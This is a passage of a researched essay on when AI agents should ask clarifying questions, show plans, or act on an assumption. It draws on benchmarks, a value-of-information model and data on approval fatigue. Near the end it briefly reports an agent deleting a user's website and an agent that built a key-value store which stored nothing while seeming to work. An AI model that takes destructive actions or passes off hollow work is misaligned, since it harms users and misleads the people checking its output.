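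Extra goals probably explain much of Qwen's decline. The share of its answers that included something the user had not wanted rose from 11% with the first prompt to 36% after it had asked questions. Gemma's share rose from 17% to 33%. In Rovers, Qwen still found 70% of the hidden goals, down from 75%, but the share of its answers with unwanted goals rose from 5% to 34%. A plan has many effects that the user doesn't care about, such as the ladder left by the cupboard in the tea drinker's plan, and talking about the plan may draw a model's attention to them. Most of Qwen's questions were about how the plan fitted the goals. For example, it asked whether the user wanted a picture of a target, given that the plan included calibrating a camera for it.

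The scoring penalises an extra goal as heavily as a missing one, even though some extra goals do little harm, such as leaving a ladder by the cupboard when nobody needs it. The scores may therefore understate how useful some of the answers were.

The simulated user probably made asking look more effective than it would be with real people. Sikes and Sreedharan gave DeepSeek's model, which played the user, the complete list of true goals. It often recited the list, so the questioner only had to copy it. A real user who could do that would be unlikely to have left any goals out. The simulated user also had none of the false beliefs that the experiment was about, because its prompt contained only the goals and the questions. It still misled the models at times, for example by saying that the user had no goals beyond those listed, when the agent couldn't see the list. Gemma's 47% in Blocksworld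 is therefore weak evidence of what questions would achieve with people. It was also the best result for any model in any domain after asking, even though the simulated user often gave the answer away.

### Why models answer straight away

People who compare chatbot replies for training usually see only the conversation so far and some candidates for the next reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this teaches models not to ask questions. A question looks like a delay next to a reply that guesses what the user meant and seems complete, because the rater never sees the better answer the question would have led to.

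Their remedy is to score a clarifying question by the answers the model gives after the user replies. Suppose two people ask who won the football final, one meaning American football and the other soccer. A direct answer can be right for only one of them, so it scores 50%. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" scores 100% if the model then gives each person the right answer. Asking "Do you want the score as well?" doesn't reveal which sport the user means, so it scores no higher than the direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages pointless questions.

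Zhang and colleagues used simulated users to apply this method to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on real search queries that often had several acceptable answers. They scored the results by F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding all the right answers without adding wrong ones. Models that never asked a question scored 21.1 to 24.8. Models that always asked one first scored 28.3 to 30.9 when a reward model trained on single replies had ranked the questions, and 32.8 to 36.5 after training with this method.

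Teaching a model when to ask proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer chose to ask 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking at random at the same rate gave a score of 23.4. In 53.7% of cases, the model's choices matched human judgements of whether the query was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Some of the benefit of always asking may also have come from hints. Asking questions improved the answers even to unambiguous queries, and GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, had been given the intended answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained that answer, but the remaining replies could still have included clues to it.

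Newer training methods make models better at recognising when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 83.95% of the time. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how far the user's reply moves a model towards the right answer. In its example, a user wants one figure from a company's accounts, but the table covers two years. A model without this training asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total of 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means and finds the correct figure, 73,260.

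### Agents that may ask and agents that must

An agent working on a long task has more chances to ask questions, and a wrong guess can do more harm. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user answered the agent's questions from the full report and said when the report didn't contain the answer. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more of the problems than when they had only the short report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

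Without instructions about asking questions, the agents almost never asked any. When the prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked nothing on 44% of the short reports. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, it asked nothing on 18% of the short reports and asked unnecessary questions on 3% of the full ones. With that same prompt, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on 36% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The Claude Sonnet models also tended to read the code first and ask only for what they couldn't find there.

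Models released since then differ just as widely. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and told agents to use a special tool to ask for anything missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models 100 times each on office tasks from *LHAW*. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work and Claude halfway through, by which time an agent may already have done the thing it should have asked about.

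Agents also ask about the wrong gaps. To estimate how much its agents' questions could have helped, *AM-Bench* replaced each run in which an agent asked with the same system's results on complete instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, the rate rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. The estimate assumes that a user would supply everything missing, so real gains would probably be smaller.

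*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and the least encouraging. It gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 tasks to do in a web browser. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds put each task in their own words. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the users' versions. They asked 609 questions in total, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

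Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting didn't help. On the users' versions, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On original instructions that called for an action, such as sending an email, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user responded with new constraints. Some of that drop may be due to the scoring, which was still based on the original task and could penalize an agent for following the new constraints.

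Even perfect questions would not have prevented most of the lost points. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the user had stated the requirement and the agent had tried but failed to meet it. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user had never mentioned. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, because the agent had stopped where the user asked it to, for instance at a draft, but the scoring expected a finished action.

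Simulated users may also make questions look more or less useful than they are. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study that replaced simulated customers with 451 people and found that the simulated ones were wordier, more polite and more complete in their first messages. If real people leave out more, a good question can recover more, but real people may also be less patient with questions.

Evidence from real users is scarcer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 stops by Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but only 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, and in others it requested things like test results or passwords. Users most often interrupted to supply missing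 technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of these users were presumably answering questions that Claude Code should have asked. Anthropic had Claude classify the stops, and acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures don't show how often an answer changed the result.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, the improvement an agent can expect from acting with the answer instead of without it. Let $G(a,\theta)$ be the worth of action $a$ to a user who wants $\theta$, let $m$ be the user's answer, and let $c$ be the cost of the question. In the simplest case, the two options are worth

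$$V_{\text{act}} = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[G(a,\theta)\big] \qquad\quad V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[G(a,\theta) \mid m\big]\Big] - c$$

and the agent should ask when the second is larger.

In a made-up example, a manager tells an assistant to shorten a report. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants a one-page summary and a 30% chance that she wants light cuts. The right version is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 0, and asking her a question subtracts 1 point.

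| Situation | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| She can't correct the result | $0.7(10) = 7$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |
| She can correct it at a cost of 2 | $0.7(10) + 0.3(8) = 9.4$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |
| The report goes straight to a client, and the wrong version costs her 50 | $0.7(10) - 0.3(50) = -8$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |
| The question is too vague to settle anything | 7 | $7 - 1 = 6$ |
| Her answer is right only 80% of the time | 7 | $0.8(10) - 1 = 7$ |

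The first and last rows assume the same task and the same doubt, but an unreliable answer removes all the benefit of asking. The second row shows why a good assistant often just produces a draft, and the third row shows why it shouldn't send one.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this calculation. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates answers to possible questions, estimates how good its next action would be after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If the user can correct it afterwards, it also counts the information it would gain from a correction.

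They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the unstated preferences, while a model specially trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked less when users could correct its answers, as recommended in the second row of the table, while the other methods asked more. More reasoning time was counterproductive for an ordinary model, GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it spent the extra effort composing an answer.

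The users were again simulated. Even with better users, the method would value a question only if the answer might favour one of the possibilities on its list. If an assistant has never considered that the manager might have a confidentiality rule in mind, it will calculate that asking about one has no value.

### Users who can't give a useful answer

People stop reading questions if they get too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" pay less and less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are routine and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic also published it to support a product change that removes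 most of these requests.

The website Hyrax reports a test in which people reviewing an agent's commands caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic filter caught 89% of the same commands. These prompts asked for permission rather than information, but a user who clicks through permission prompts is also unlikely to think hard about a question on what they want after answering many others that day.

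Even an attentive user may answer a question based on the same false belief that made her request wrong. In the rent story, a user who thinks the payment will go on her credit card would say yes to "Shall I pay your rent now?" She would probably say no to "I can only pay from your current account, which would leave it empty. Shall I go ahead?" The second question works because she learns from it something she didn't know about the assistant. The assistant can ask it without knowing what she believes, as long as it knows which facts about its own action would matter to most people.

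Other users can't answer because they don't know. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's model asked about details of the code that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often stopped improving, or got worse, as the number of questions grew.

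Users who haven't decided what they want are harder to help, because the form of a question can affect their answer, as it did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. Someone who had no view on whether her dinner guests should sit outside may give one just because an assistant asked, and the assistant will then treat it as a requirement. Describing a few options and their consequences is fairer to these users than asking a yes-or-no question, though the choice of options still influences the answer.

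### Showing a plan before acting

An agent can also say what it intends to do and let the user object, which doesn't require it to guess what is missing. A plan that reads "transfer the rent from your current account today" would alert a user who expected a card payment at the end of the month, even if the agent didn't know that the account or the date mattered.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to separate requests for permission. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission requests, and infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. This may be right, but users would reject more plans even if they read both equally carefully, because a plan contains many decisions, any of which could be wrong, and comes when changes take little work. A test like the one with dangerous commands,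 but with faults planted in plans, would give a better comparison.

A plan also helps only if someone reads it. Grigorev, whose website Claude Code deleted, had not checked the agent's list of changes. Anthropic's figures suggest that people check individual steps less as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users still supervise it, interrupting in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, but an interruption after a payment or deletion is too late to prevent it.

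Even a careful reader can approve a bad plan. The user with two switches would agree to "press the left switch" unless the agent also stated the result it expected. Plans also often fail to reveal what the agent will leave out, because an omission isn't a step. The agent that built a key-value store without saving any values could have described its work as generating each value on request, and a reader impressed by the speed might not have noticed that nothing was stored.

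When mistakes are easy to undo, an agent can state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns agents that research a topic and write a report, treats this as a separate response from asking a question or failing to notice a gap. The assistant with the manager's report could deliver a one-page summary and say that it had assumed she wanted one. She wouldn't have to answer a question first, and she would lose only a little time if the assumption was wrong. A wrong guess about the rent means overdraft fees, so before paying, the assistant should show her the account, the date and the balance that would remain.
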